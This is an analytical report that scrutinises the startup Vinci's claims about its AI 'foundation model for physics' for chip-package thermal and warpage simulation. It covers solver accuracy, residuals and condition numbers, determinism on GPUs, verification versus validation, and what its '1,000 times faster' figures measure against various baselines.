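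This shortcut doesn't work when the structure changes. Halving the oxide's conductivity in the worked example doubles only the oxide's part of the rise, from 7.1 K to 14.3 K, and in a real package it would also change the paths the heat takes. Vinci says its model handles new structures zero-shot, meaning without training or tuning for that design. That is much harder than what Therm-FM did, and if the model does it alone, Vinci is well ahead of the published research on chip heat.

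### Vinci's definition and Continuous Physics Reasoning

Vinci gives its own definition in Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundation Model For Physics*, a post that it sponsored. The post lists five requirements:

- The model applies to new designs, shapes and operating conditions without retraining.
- The same inputs always give the same outputs.
- Its developers benchmark the outputs against trusted finite element solvers.
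- Results are available throughout the design work.
- Engineers do little manual setup or meshing.

An ordinary finite element program already meets much of this definition. It doesn't need retraining for a new design because it isn't trained at all. It mainly lacks automatic setup and the speed to be available all the time. The five requirements describe what the engineer gets and don't include using a neural network to compute the answer, so a fast, fully automated solver with no AI could qualify.

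The model is supposed to enable a way of working called Continuous Physics Reasoning. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Simulation Checkpoints To Continuous Physics*, also sponsored by Vinci, criticizes current practice because each simulation result holds only for the exact shape, materials and loads in that run, and a team may discover a hot spot several design decisions too late. With continuous reasoning, an engineer would see the likely effect of changing a material or a power map while still considering the change. Specialists would still do the final checks before manufacturing.

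Kabaria goes further in Electronic Design's *Rethinking How Physics is Used in Hardware Design*, describing temperatures and warpage that update in real time as the engineer edits. The only run time he gave Chowdhry was about 30 minutes for each version of a two-chip package, which is not real time. At that speed, one machine could check 48 versions in a day, a big change for a team used to waiting days for one, but "continuous" is still partly an ambition. Vinci's *Physics Applications* (2026), a job advertisement from June, gives the goal as cutting validation from hours to seconds.

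### What Vinci has disclosed about the system

The October announcement on Simplify lists four parts: automated design understanding and preparation, "agentic orchestration", the foundation model, and physics kernels written for GPUs. Agentic orchestration usually means AI programs choose and run the steps of a job, though Vinci does not explain what its version does. Electronics For You's *A Startup Building An AI Copilot For Physics* describes the preparation step as automatic meshing on GPUs, directly from a chip's layout files.

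Vinci has been inconsistent about whether its system uses meshing. Kabaria's *Electronic Design* article contrasts the system with tools that rely on meshing, while the February 2026 release, as D2P Magazine reported it, advertised "completely automated meshing". Most likely the software makes a mesh and the engineer never has to deal with it.

The most detailed information about the model comes from the two job advertisements. The February one lists experience with transformers whose attention, the mechanism that relates one part of the input to another, is restricted to nearby regions or arranged in levels from coarse to fine. This would suit a package, where most heat effects are local but some reach across the whole assembly. The same advertisement gives the size of the training data as more than 45 terabytes, about 25 times as much as GPhyT's. The June advertisement gives it as "PetaBytes",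 so either the collection grew more than twentyfold in under four months or the two figures measure different things. Vinci produces the data with its own software. According to the June advertisement, the model gives steady-state solutions, with changes over time still to come.

According to both advertisements, the model already runs on a billion voxels, which are small cubes of space. If each voxel is 1 micron wide, a billion of them fill a cube 1 millimetre on a side, but a single layer of a 100-millimetre package, one voxel thick, needs 10 billion. So the model cannot process a whole package at that resolution at once, and Vinci must divide the package up, simplify parts of it or use larger voxels where little is happening.

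Electronics For You reports that Vinci also works with Raissi, who is now at the University of California, Riverside, and with scientists from Stanford and UCSF. According to UC Riverside's page *Dr. Maziar Raissi*, his group's central aim is to build physical laws directly into neural networks. Vinci may therefore score its model partly on how well its outputs satisfy the equations. But the product cannot be a plain physics-informed network of the 2019 kind, because that would need retraining for every new package.

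### How a learned model and a solver can share the work

Vinci's system contains both a learned model and conventional physics solvers, and its reliability depends heavily on what each one computes. If the model computes the whole answer and the solvers are used only for occasional checks, the product is a surrogate model with unusually broad training, and it could make the same kinds of mistakes as other surrogates.

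It is safer to use the model's prediction as a starting guess for a solver, which then corrects it. Many solvers reduce the error by about the same factor at each step. If an engineer wants an error of one part in a million, a guess within 1% covers two of the six factors of ten, so it saves a third of the steps. A guess within 0.1% saves half, so a good guess alone would not make heat simulation 1,000 times faster. The saving can be larger for fluid flow, where solvers have more trouble getting close to the answer. NAFEMS's *NVIDIA AI Physics Simulation Reshapes Engineering* reports a 500-fold speedup from combining GPUs with accurate starting states from AI. It attributes a factor of 50 to GPUs in fluid simulations, which would leave about 10 for the AI.

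The model can save more time as a preconditioner, a quick approximate method that the solver uses at every step. The solver measures how far its current answer is from satisfying the equations, the model turns that mismatch into a correction, and the process repeats. If each correction removes 90% of the error, six rounds reduce it a millionfold. With either a preconditioner or a starting guess, the solver stops only when the answer satisfies the equations closely enough, so a poor model mostly slows the solver down.

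A learned model can also replace part of the geometry. Engineers already use averaged blocks in place of fine wiring, and Bloomfield and colleagues computed theirs from samples 2 microns square. One layer of a 100-millimetre package would contain 2.5 billion such samples. At one second each, simulating them all would take a single processor about 79 years, although many would be identical. A trained network could estimate the averages much faster. But the solver doesn't correct the averages, so any error in them, such as the one Elahi and colleagues found, stays in the final answer, however precisely the solver computes the rest.

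Replacing fine geometry would also help explain how one model could handle unfamiliar designs. Whole packages vary greatly, but a few microns of wiring contain a limited range of shapes and materials. A company could generate training examples that cover most of them, so a new package would consist mostly of pieces similar to those in the training data.

### Which arrangement fits Vinci

Vinci's public descriptions do not settle whether a solver takes part in each run, but most of the evidence suggests that one does. Electronics For You lists GPU solvers alongside the AI and reports that the software shows users residual norms, which measure how far a result is from satisfying the equations. D2P Magazine also quotes the phrase "first-principles convergence at scale" from the February release. A solver converges when its repeated steps settle on an answer, whereas a network that answers in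 one pass has no repeated steps.

Vinci's job advertisement of 24 February 2026 lists elasticity, the equations that govern how solid materials stretch and bend, among those Vinci still planned to add to the model. On the same day, Vinci launched its product for stress and warpage, which has to solve those equations. Taken literally, the advertisement means that conventional code did the mechanical part of the new product, though its writer may have been careless or meant only more difficult cases.

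Vinci also seems to use the usual averaging from small samples. Kabaria told Chowdhry that the study of the two-chip package included "hundreds of finite element simulations for material characterization" followed by a simulation of the full package. In *Vinci's physics-informed model*, a discussion on an engineering forum, a participant who had read a Vinci paper also concluded that the workflow was multiscale, and guessed that the AI might do the averaging. Kabaria said the material step used finite element simulations, which is some evidence against that guess.

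The sizes Vinci quotes fit this reading too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Deterministic, Solver-Accurate Thermal and Warpage Analysis at Manufacturing Resolution*, a summary of a Vinci white paper, says package geometries can have hundreds of billions of degrees of freedom. The October announcement says the platform handles more than 15 billion. If both figures count the same thing, the largest problems must be shrunk before Vinci solves them. The white paper criticises standard tools for averaging wiring into blocks that conduct equally well in every direction. Averaging it into blocks with a separate conductivity for each direction would avoid that criticism.

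The February release, however, describes Vinci as a layer that reasons over physical laws, with solver-grade methods "serving as external verification". Read literally, this means that the model produces the answer and solvers only check it. That is hard to reconcile with the other statements, and it may be marketing language for a system in which the model and solvers are closely connected. Most likely, GPU solvers compute the final result on an automatically generated mesh, and the learned model makes them faster, as a preconditioner or by handling small regions. If so, "foundation model for physics" describes only one component, and much of the product's value lies in the meshing and the solvers.

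### The dispute over surrogates

Kabaria sorts the competition into traditional simulation software, surrogates and foundation models. Kabaria told Nenni that surrogates can work well on narrow problems but usually need a lot of training data, and need retraining when conditions change. Chip designs change quickly, and the data needed to train a surrogate on them is often secret.

In independent research, Huang and colleagues also write that changing a chip's structure, materials or operating conditions typically requires new finite element simulations and training a model from scratch. Scientific Computing World's *MIT researchers develop AI models that learn physics more efficently* describes the same weakness in learned simulation generally.

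A surrogate maker would reply that most engineering consists of variations on similar designs. PhysicsX's *On Machine Learning Methods for Physics* argues that a design space can be very large while the solutions within it are fairly similar. Training is also easier to justify when a team has many variants to test. According to Huang and colleagues, a typical exploration requires hundreds to thousands of simulations, each taking minutes to hours. If a pre-trained model needs 30 simulations to adapt to a new chip and the team wants to test 1,000 variants, adapting the model takes 3% as many simulations as simulating every variant.

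Surrogate suppliers could reply to the secrecy argument that their models can also train behind the customer's firewall, on simulations the customer already has. The designs never leave, and the model learns the kind of product that the customer makes. Vinci still has an advantage, because a supplier that trains on one chipmaker's secret designs cannot reuse the result for a rival. Each customer therefore bears the full cost of training, while Vinci trains once and sells the same model to everyone. But Vinci has to anticipate designs that it never sees. The February advertisement calls for "feedback loops from deployed production environments", which might carry error reports rather than designs.

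PhysicsX's founder, Robin Tuluie, now works with what Penn State's *How Can Deep Learning Improve Physics and Engineering?* (2026) calls large physics models. If these models need only a few examples of each new product, the objection that they must be retrained for each one is much weaker.

The stronger argument for Vinci is about designs unlike any in the training data. A surrogate can get such a design wrong without any sign of the error. A system with a solver in the loop would usually take longer but still reach the right answer for the model it was given. However, that advantage comes from the solver, which a surrogate maker could also add.

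## What "solver-accurate" and "deterministic" mean

Vinci describes its results as "solver-accurate" and "deterministic". A solver-accurate result matches what an established finite element analysis (FEA) solver would give for the same problem. Kabaria described this to Chowdhry as "aligned with trusted FEA solver baselines". Vinci's software and the solver could agree and both be wrong about the chip. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, which is useful but has little to do with accuracy.

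### Four sources of error

| Source of error | Example | Does agreement with an established solver rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished solving | The program stops before heat balances at every point | Yes, if the established solver finished properly |
| Coarse mesh | One element covers both a hot spot and its cooler surroundings | Only if the established solver used a fine enough mesh |
| Wrong inputs | The conductivity, power map or cooling differs from the real one | No, if both programs use the same inputs |
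| Missing physics | The model assumes perfect contact at a joint that has come apart | No, if both programs leave out the same effect |

A test of *3D-ICE 4.0* (2025), a program that simulates heat in stacked chips, illustrates the mesh problem. When the program left each layer undivided, its temperatures over time differed markedly from those of COMSOL, a commercial finite element program. The two agreed well once 3D-ICE split the layers that most resist vertical heat flow into thinner ones. A comparison with a second program that used the same undivided layers might not have revealed the problem.

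Wrong inputs are harder to detect. The worked example of oxide and silicon used an oxide conductivity of 1.4 W/mK and gave a temperature rise of 23.1 K. If the layer contained wiring that conducts at 0.65 W/mK, the measured value mentioned earlier, the rise would be 31.3 K. Two solvers given 1.4 would agree on 23.1 K to many decimal places, and both would be about 8 K too low. Clark, Marinis and Hanson, of the Draper Laboratory, found that the common practice of averaging conductivities by volume overestimates how well a package conducts heat, especially through its thickness.

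Even a very detailed model leaves some physics out. *Full-Scale GPU-Accelerated Transient EM-Thermal-Mechanical Co-Simulation for Early-Stage Design of Advanced Packages* (2026) models a package 60 millimetres wide with 26 layers and gives every feature its own material properties instead of averaging them. But it assumes that all the layers stay perfectly bonded, so no solver can find a gap between them using this model. In a real package, a one-micron gap filled with air, which conducts at about 0.026 W/mK, would add a temperature difference of about 38 K at a heat flow of 1 watt per square millimetre.

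### Residual and error

A solver can measure the residual, which is how far its proposed answer is from satisfying the discretised equations. It cannot measure its error directly, because that would require the correct answer. For heat, the discretised equations have the form Ax = b, where x is the list of unknown temperatures, b is the heat put in at each point, and the matrix A describes how well the points conduct heat to one another and to the surroundings.

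If the solver proposes x̂, the residual is r = b − Ax̂, in watts, and the error is e = x − x̂, in kelvins. Since Ax = b, it follows that Ae = r, or e = A⁻¹r. Double bars, as in ‖r‖, stand for the overall size of a list of numbers, or for the most that a matrix can stretch one. So ‖e‖ is at most ‖A⁻¹‖‖r‖, and ‖b‖ is at most ‖A‖‖x‖. Combining the two gives:

‖e‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ × ‖r‖/‖b‖, where κ = ‖A‖‖A⁻¹‖

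Here κ is the condition number, and the relative error is at most κ times the relative residual. With a condition number of 10⁸ and a relative residual of 10⁻⁶, the error could be as much as 100 times the size of the answer. The small residual doesn't guarantee an accurate answer in this case, though the actual error may still be tiny.

Both outcomes can occur in a model with only two points. Suppose a conductor between them passes 1 watt per kelvin of temperature difference. One watt enters at the first point and one watt leaves at the second. Near-perfect insulation between the second point and the surroundings passes 4 × 10⁻⁸ watts per kelvin. The condition number is about 10⁸, and the correct temperatures are 1 K and 0 K above the surroundings.

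A proposed answer of 36 K and 35 K is 35 K too hot at both points. But the insulation lets so little heat through that the imbalance is only 1.4 millionths of a watt, a relative residual of about 10⁻⁶. An almost perfect answer of 1.0000005 K and −0.0000005 K has the same relative residual, so the residual alone can't show which answer is accurate.

A real package has a cooler attached, so it loses heat much more easily than this. Large condition numbers are still normal in detailed simulations. For heat conduction, the condition number grows roughly with the square of the number of elements across the shape, so it can reach around 10⁸ with 10,000 elements across. Large differences in conductivity push it higher. Engineers therefore often tighten the solver's tolerance and check whether the temperatures still change.

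The residual norms that Vinci's software shows users correspond to ‖r‖ in the formula. A large residual norm can show that the solver has not finished. But an answer with a residual of zero could still be wrong because of a coarse mesh, wrong inputs or missing physics, since the residual only measures how well the answer fits the equations the solver received. Electronics For You reports that the software also shows "confidence metrics", which could cover more, but the article does not explain how Vinci calculates them.

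### Verification, validation and sign-off

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means determining that a computational model accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution, so it covers errors from incomplete solving and coarse meshes. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. It also tests the inputs and the choice of physics, and it requires measurements.

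Verification includes estimating the numerical error in each new result. *How Do You Verify the Accuracy of Engineering Simulations?*, a page by the simulation software company ESRD, describes one method, in which engineers use more complex formulas within each element, watch the answer settle, and extrapolate to estimate the remaining error. They can do the same with smaller elements. For example, one mesh might give a temperature rise of 22.0 K, and a mesh with elements half as wide might give 22.8 K. If halving the width cuts the error to a quarter, the remaining error is a third of the change, about 0.27 K, and the best estimate is 23.07 K.

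Researchers often use "validation" more loosely. Elahi and colleagues use it for comparing their averaged wiring model with a more detailed simulation, and Huang and colleagues for a similar comparison with COMSOL. In a post on Semiconductor Engineering, Vinci calls its benchmarking against other solvers "solver-grounded validation". Under the engineering definitions, all of these comparisons are closer to verification.

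The difference matters most at sign-off, when a company formally approves a design for manufacturing. Vinci describes its results as suitable for this. A chip maker needs to know that the predicted temperature plus a realistic allowance for error stays below the limit. For example, the limit might be 105 °C and the prediction 98 °C, with these estimated errors:

- unfinished solving: 0.1 K
- mesh: 0.5 K
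- inputs: 4 K
- missing physics: 3 K

If the errors are independent, engineers can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives an allowance of 5.0 K. The design then passes, at 103 °C. A perfect solver and mesh would reduce the allowance by only about 0.03 K. If the inputs were uncertain by 8 K instead of 4 K, the allowance would be 8.6 K and the design would fail.

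The figures for inputs and missing physics have to come from measurements, often on test chips with built-in heaters and temperature sensors. The test chips need to resemble the new design, since a model that works for a chip beside its memory may fail for stacked chips. The company also needs a record of the inputs, settings and software version so that others can repeat the calculation.

Early design work tolerates more error. If the same wrong conductivity makes two layouts look 8 K too cool, the simulation still ranks them correctly. A tool can therefore be useful for comparing designs before anyone has validated it well enough for sign-off.

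### Determinism

Comparisons also depend on getting the same answer each time. If two runs of an unchanged design differ by 0.5 K, an engineer can't tell whether an edit that appears to lower the temperature by 0.3 K helped. Lopez Research's notes for its podcast with Kabaria describe the requirement as the same answer every time, no matter who asks.

A deterministic program can give the same wrong answer on every run. In the worked example, a program that leaves out the oxide always gives a temperature rise of 16.0 K, although the correct value is 23.1 K.

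Neural networks can be deterministic too. After training, a network's weights (the numbers it has learned) stay fixed, and the network only multiplies, adds and applies fixed functions. A tiny network that computes 20 × power + 3 always gives 23 for a power of 1. Chatbots give varying answers mainly because their software chooses each word partly at random, and a network that predicts temperatures doesn't need that randomness. Kabaria told Nenni that engineering organisations cannot rely on tools that behave "probabilistically". But an ordinary surrogate model can also give the same answer every time, so determinism alone does not make Vinci's product better than one.

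Exact repeatability is harder on GPUs. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, but subtracting first, as in (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, gives 1. A GPU divides a large sum among thousands of parallel threads and, unless the programmer fixes the order, may add their results in whatever order the threads finish. Two runs can therefore differ in the last digits.

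Such differences are usually harmless, but a large condition number can magnify them. With a condition number of 10⁸, double precision still leaves about eight reliable digits. Single precision, which is faster on many GPUs and keeps about seven digits, might leave none. The differences can also make a solver stop a step earlier or later. Programmers can avoid most of this by fixing the order of additions, which usually makes the solver slower, but a different GPU or a new software version may still change the last digits.

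Vinci's sponsored post does not specify whether outputs must match to the last digit or across different GPUs. Agreement within a small tolerance would be enough for most engineering decisions.

### "Without hallucinations"

A language model hallucinates when it produces something plausible but false. The equivalent in simulation is a believable but wrong temperature map. Vinci advertises simulations "without hallucinations", and Kabaria explained the idea in *Reinventing Semiconductor Packaging*, an episode of the podcast Advantest Talks Semi recorded before the product's commercial release.

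Kabaria acknowledged that the AI model hallucinates. A physics-based program checks the model's guess and corrects it if necessary before the user sees it. This could be consistent with the February 2026 release, because solver methods could serve as "external verification" and also repair the guesses that fail. Guesses that pass might then reach the user unchanged.

The accuracy of the answers then depends heavily on how strict the check is. If it relies on the residual alone, a loose tolerance could let a bad guess through, as with the answer that was 35 K too hot. Kabaria expected about a fifth of the answers to take much longer than the rest, presumably because the guesses behind them needed more correction. The system may have changed since the recording. At the time, Vinci planned to train a separate model for each kind of physics, but it now advertises a single one.

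"Without hallucinations" therefore most reasonably means that every answer satisfies the discretised equations to some tolerance before the user receives it. This would prevent a network from returning a made-up temperature map, but it would not catch a mistake in preparing the problem. For example, if the automated software mislabelled a layer of insulator as copper, the solver could return an accurate solution for the wrong material.

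Vinci also promised "guaranteed accuracy" in its December 2025 release. On the podcast, Kabaria used that phrase to describe the same process of checking and correcting, and contrasted it with chatbots, whose users have to check the answers themselves. Asked whether the answers would be correct 100% of the time, Kabaria called that the goal but said 100% doesn't really exist, since some designs will always fall outside what the model has learned. Kabaria expected the physics step to produce the right answer in those cases. Vinci kept "without hallucinations" in its February release but dropped "guaranteed accuracy".

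### How customers have tested the results

Vinci's main evidence of accuracy is that more than ten semiconductor companies compared its results with those from their existing finite element solvers and with experimental data. In its February release, Vinci said its software matched or exceeded the accuracy of established methods "in every case". In its December release, it said the results correlated closely with experimental data "in several instances", so probably all the companies compared Vinci with a solver and only some compared it with measurements.

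These tests are good evidence that the software solves heat problems correctly, because the companies have experienced engineers and a strong interest in finding mistakes before they rely on a new tool. Kabaria told Nenni that Vinci runs its software on customers' real designs and compares the outputs with baselines those customers already trust, which is a harder test than a demonstration the vendor designed.

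The evidence for warpage is weaker. Vinci had already cited tests by "more than ten" companies in December, before it launched the warpage product, so most of those tests were probably about heat. Vinci repeated the number in its February release but didn't say how many of the companies had tested warpage.

It is also unclear what counts as a match, because Vinci's two releases and Kabaria's interviews give no error in degrees or microns. *Towards AI-Assisted Design of Thermal Management Strategies*, a conference paper by Kabaria, Osentoski and eight co-authors, contains the early research. IEEE (2024) lists it in the proceedings of a packaging conference in Singapore.

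"Exceeded" is harder to support than "matched", because a comparison with a customer's solver can show at best that their results agree. Greater accuracy is plausible, since averaging the wiring can cause large errors, as Elahi and colleagues found, and a program that kept more detail could do much better. But its results would then differ from those of a customer's solver that used averages, and showing which was right would require measurements or a fully detailed simulation.

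Published results for other methods give examples of useful accuracy figures. *Self-Attention to Operator Learning-based 3D-IC Thermal Simulation* tested a neural operator on 20 power patterns and reports that its highest and lowest temperatures were within 0.25 K of those from established simulators. Huang and colleagues simplified a package model from over 28.5 million elements to 8,405 and report a temperature error of 0.63% against the detailed version. As with Elahi and colleagues' percentages, the error in kelvin depends on what the percentage is measured against, since 0.63% is about 2.2 K of an absolute temperature of 350 K but only 0.3 K of a 50 K rise.

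A low average error can hide large local errors. Altair's *Accuracy and Quality*, a help page for a competing AI product, recommends checking a trained model's mean absolute error against known values. But a package with a mean error of 0.1 K could still have one small hot spot where the prediction is 10 K too low. For sign-off, the largest error near the hottest point matters more than the mean.

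On the podcast, Kabaria advised companies to run tens of examples before trusting the software. If 30 test designs all matched, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes the 30 designs are typical of the ones the company will simulate later.

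## What "1,000 times faster" measures

When Vinci advertises simulations up to 1,000 times faster than conventional tools, "faster" could refer to any of three quantities:

- Run time is how long the computer takes to solve one prepared problem.
- Turnaround is the time from a design change to a usable answer, including preparing the model and waiting for a specialist.
- Throughput is the number of simulations a team finishes in a day.

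They can improve by very different amounts. A team with ten times as many computers can finish ten times as many simulations a day, but each one takes as long as before. A faster solver barely shortens turnaround if engineers spend most of their time on other steps. In the Sandia example, the computer ran for one week out of about 31, so a solver 1,000 times faster would have shortened the job by only 3%. Automating the six months of meshing would have made the job about six times as fast.

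Vinci has used the number 1,000 for both speed and throughput. In December 2025, it promised "1,000x faster simulations" and results in seconds instead of days. In April 2026, Kabaria told Nenni that teams could often run up to 1,000 times more simulations in the same engineering time, and said this kind of change matters much more than raw speed.

Sources also word the claim differently. Vinci usually writes "up to", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the figure applies "in some cases", and Eclipse advertises "more than 1000×" on its page about the company. Electronics For You attributes the gain to the combination of automatic meshing, AI, GPU solvers and workflow automation, which suggests that the comparison covers whole workflows, including the engineer's setup time.

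### The published examples

| Example | Before | With Vinci | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warpage of large boards and packages | Not given | About 30 minutes from layout file to result | Unknown |
| Package with two stacked chips | "Days" | About 30 minutes per configuration | 48 for each day replaced |
| One engineer's batch of simulations | Not given | More than 20,000 in 24 hours | Unknown |
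| Simulating a design change | Two weeks later | One day later | 14 |

A process that takes 30 minutes after a 1,000-fold speedup would have taken 30,000 minutes, or about 21 days, before it. That is long for a computer run but plausible for a team that has to simplify the geometry, build a mesh and wait for a specialist.

The warpage benchmark comes from Vinci's February release. The software read layout files of about 1 gigabyte, prepared and meshed the models, and solved them. The designs included boards a metre on a side with features as small as 20 microns, and packages 100 millimetres on a side with some features smaller than a micron. Vinci gives no earlier time for comparison because it considers the job infeasible with traditional workflows. If so, the benchmark is more impressive than a speedup, but it doesn't yield a ratio. The file size is a poor guide to the difficulty, because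 a layout file stores only the outlines of shapes and can store a repeated pattern once.

The two-chip study is closer to a real comparison. Kabaria told Chowdhry that the chips were joined by hybrid bonding, which connects their copper pads directly without solder, and that the study covered many combinations of geometry, materials and boundary conditions. Each combination took about 30 minutes on AMD's MI300X processors, while traditional approaches would typically take days. Vinci's simulation would be 96 times faster if the traditional approach took two days, and 240 times faster if it took five. Kabaria did not say how many processors Vinci used or what hardware the traditional approach would run on.

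The same study included hundreds of small simulations to find the materials' averaged properties. If Vinci ran 300 of them one after another in each half hour, each could take at most 6 seconds, and that would leave no time to simulate the full package. Vinci more likely ran many at once or reused their results between configurations.

The batch of 20,000 simulations that Eclipse reported in December 2025 averaged one every 4.3 seconds. That is throughput, and each simulation could have taken much longer. At 30 minutes each, 20,000 simulations would take 10,000 hours of machine time, so finishing them in a day would require about 417 machines working in parallel. The simulations were probably of much smaller problems than the two-chip package.

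If the simulations ran one at a time, a tool 1,000 times slower would take 72 minutes for each and finish 20 a day. That is a reasonable pace for a modest heat simulation, so this example fits the advertised number more easily than the other published ones. The speed would be less impressive if only the power changed between runs, because engineers can get those answers by adding up earlier results.

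The last example, from Albertson, is turnaround, and a factor of 14 is compatible with a much larger gain in part of the work. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the overall speedup as

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If 13 of the 14 days became 1,000 times faster, they would shrink to about 19 minutes, but the remaining day would stay the same. The overall speedup would be 13.8. Even an instant solver could only raise it to 14. At that point, a team would gain more from shortening the last day, whatever takes up that time, than from a faster simulation.

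### What 15 billion unknowns require

In the October announcement on Simplify, Vinci says its platform analyses designs with more than 15 billion degrees of freedom in minutes rather than hours or days. That could mean a speedup of 1,440 times, from one day to one minute, or only 4 times, from two hours to 30 minutes. The size of the problem is more informative than the time, because it limits how the software can work.

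At 8 bytes per number, one list of 15 billion unknowns fills 120 gigabytes. An MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to the conference slides *Enabling heterogenous integration through chiplet architectures* (2024), so it can hold one such list but not two. A common solver, the conjugate gradient method, needs at least four: the current answer, the residual, the direction of the next correction and an intermediate result. Storing the equations takes far more memory:

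| What the solver stores | Memory | MI300X processors needed |
|---|---|---|
| One list of unknowns | 120 GB | 1 |
| Four lists | 480 GB | 3 |
| All the equations for heat, 27 numbers per unknown | 3.2 TB | 17 |
| All the equations for bending, 81 numbers per unknown | 9.7 TB | 51 |

A server with eight of these processors has about 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the lists but not the equations, even if using single precision for heat halved the total. So Vinci either uses several servers for its largest problems or avoids keeping all the equations in GPU memory. Vinci could recompute them at every step, which is easy on a regular grid because every piece has the same shape and only the material changes. It could also keep them in main memory and copy them to the GPU in portions.

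The second method is practical on some machines. NVIDIA describes a system that moves 900 gigabytes per second between main memory and the GPU. At that rate, one pass through 3.2 terabytes takes 3.6 seconds, and 500 passes take half an hour. Whether the solver finishes in minutes therefore depends on the number of passes. Without a preconditioner, the conjugate gradient method can need tens of thousands of steps when the condition number is 10⁸, and 10,000 steps would take 10 hours. With a preconditioner as good as the one in the earlier example, six steps would be enough, and moving the data would take well under a minute. The preconditioner would add its own running time.

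A learned model could be that preconditioner, but so could a conventional method such as multigrid, which corrects the large-scale part of the error on coarser meshes. Solving 15 billion unknowns in minutes is therefore evidence of a well-engineered GPU solver, but it does not show how much the AI contributes.

Vinci's figure of 15 billion also gives a clue about the mesh. One layer of 20-micron elements across a board one metre square has 50,001 × 50,001 corners on each face. With three unknowns at every corner, the two faces have 15.0 billion unknowns. The match may be a coincidence. But real boards have many layers, so a uniform mesh at that resolution would exceed 15 billion, which again suggests that Vinci simplifies some parts of a design.

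### How the baseline changes the speedup

A speedup is the baseline program's running time divided by the new program's, so a slower baseline raises it just as a faster product does. Hardware alone can change it by a factor of ten. In *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026), a neural network that replaced a solver for oscillating chemical reactions was 72 times as fast when both ran on the same CPU. With the network on a GPU and the solver still on the CPU, it was 734 times as fast. In a gas flow test, the same change raised the speedup from 26 to 186. According to the paper, people who run such solvers at scale would typically put them on GPUs too.

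Vinci's physics kernel was written for GPUs, as Gayton noted, so the fairest baseline for judging its method is a conventional solver on similar GPUs. A customer whose engineers still run simulations on CPUs has good reason to compare Vinci with that setup instead, because that is what it would replace. That comparison should include the price of the new hardware.

The two programs also need similar accuracy, because a solver can finish sooner by using a coarser, less accurate mesh. Jae-Gyung Ahn of AMD, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Beating The Heat In 3D Packages*, found that a 200-micron mesh took about 13 times as much solver time as a 1,000-micron mesh, while a 500-micron mesh took only 1.4 times as much. If a new program is only as accurate as the 1,000-micron mesh, timing it against the 200-micron mesh inflates its speedup by a factor of about 13.

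If Vinci's software models in detail the wiring that the customer's solver averages into blocks, the ratio of run times understates the improvement, because Vinci's software is doing more work. A comparison with a conventional solver at the same level of detail would be fairer, but that solver might never finish.

Setup time matters most for the first simulation of a design. Suppose an engineer takes three days to prepare a model, the solver takes one more, and Vinci's software does everything in 30 minutes. Vinci's software is then 192 times faster if setup is counted and 48 times faster if it isn't. If the engineer reuses the mesh for 100 different power maps, the old process takes 103 days and the new one 50 hours, so the speedup including setup falls to 49 times. Automatic setup therefore helps teams most when they keep changing the geometry, which is how Vinci wants engineers to work.

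### Weak baselines in published research

Researchers have often compared neural networks with slow solvers. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and related problems. The review required comparisons to be made at equal accuracy or equal run time, with an efficient conventional method as the baseline. Of the 76 articles that reported beating a conventional solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. Two were doubtful, and the other 14 used strong baselines and tended to report smaller gains.

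They then repeated ten of the comparisons with better conventional solvers. In nine cases the better solver was at least 100 times as fast as the one in the original article, and in seven it beat the neural network. One of the ten comparisons tested the Fourier neural operator, which its developers had reported as up to 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver. That solver used a grid of 64 × 64 points. A different conventional method reached the same accuracy with 7 × 7 cells, and the network was 7 times as fast as that method.

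In another case, a network solved the equation for steady heat in a uniform flat sheet. It had appeared up to 12 times faster, but it was 35 to 500 times slower than LU decomposition, which solves the equations by systematic elimination. LU works very well on small flat problems but needs too much memory for billions of unknowns in three dimensions, so this result would not carry over to a full chip package.

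McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave failures unpublished. Among 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Their review covered articles up to April 2023 and excluded solid mechanics, which includes warpage. The review is a reason to ask what baseline Vinci used, but it isn't evidence that Vinci chose a weak one. Companies testing the software on their own designs have good reason to compare it with the best solver they own.

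Newer studies have looked more carefully at when neural networks pay off. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, include the cost of producing training data and of training and tuning the network, and allow the conventional solver to run at lower accuracy. The basic calculation is

N = C ÷ (s − m)

where C is the total cost before the first use, s is the solver's cost per simulation at equal accuracy, m is the network's, and N is the number of simulations needed to recover C. If preparation costs 100,000 processor hours and each use saves 20, the network pays for itself after 5,000 simulations. For Vinci, those 5,000 could come from all its customers together.

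Zhang and colleagues found that neural solvers tend to become more worthwhile as problems get harder, which is encouraging for their use on chip packages. However, *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) found that conventional solvers do better when the required accuracy is high enough, even on problems chosen to favour the networks. Vinci needs to solve its customers' very hard problems accurately enough for sign-off.

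Fair comparisons are also hard to make afterwards. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) recommends reporting the computation needed for preparation and for each use, along with the break-even number, and comparing the method with a strong conventional solver. Its own audit of one neural method relied on published numbers for the competing networks because their code was not available.

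### What conventional solvers gain from GPUs

GPUs have made conventional solvers much faster without any AI. According to the NAFEMS article mentioned earlier, they speed up fluid simulation by a factor of 50. If heat simulation gained as much, a product 1,000 times as fast as a solver on ordinary processors would be only 20 times as fast as the same solver on GPUs. Heat and fluid problems differ, so the GPU speedup for chip packages could be higher or lower.

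Better programming can make a solver much faster on the same hardware. According to NVIDIA, Autodesk's research group made its fluid solver XLB about 8 times as fast on a single GPU, and cut its memory use to between a third and a half, by switching to a programming framework designed for simulation. A comparison with "a GPU solver" could therefore still overstate the speedup eightfold if that solver is poorly optimized.

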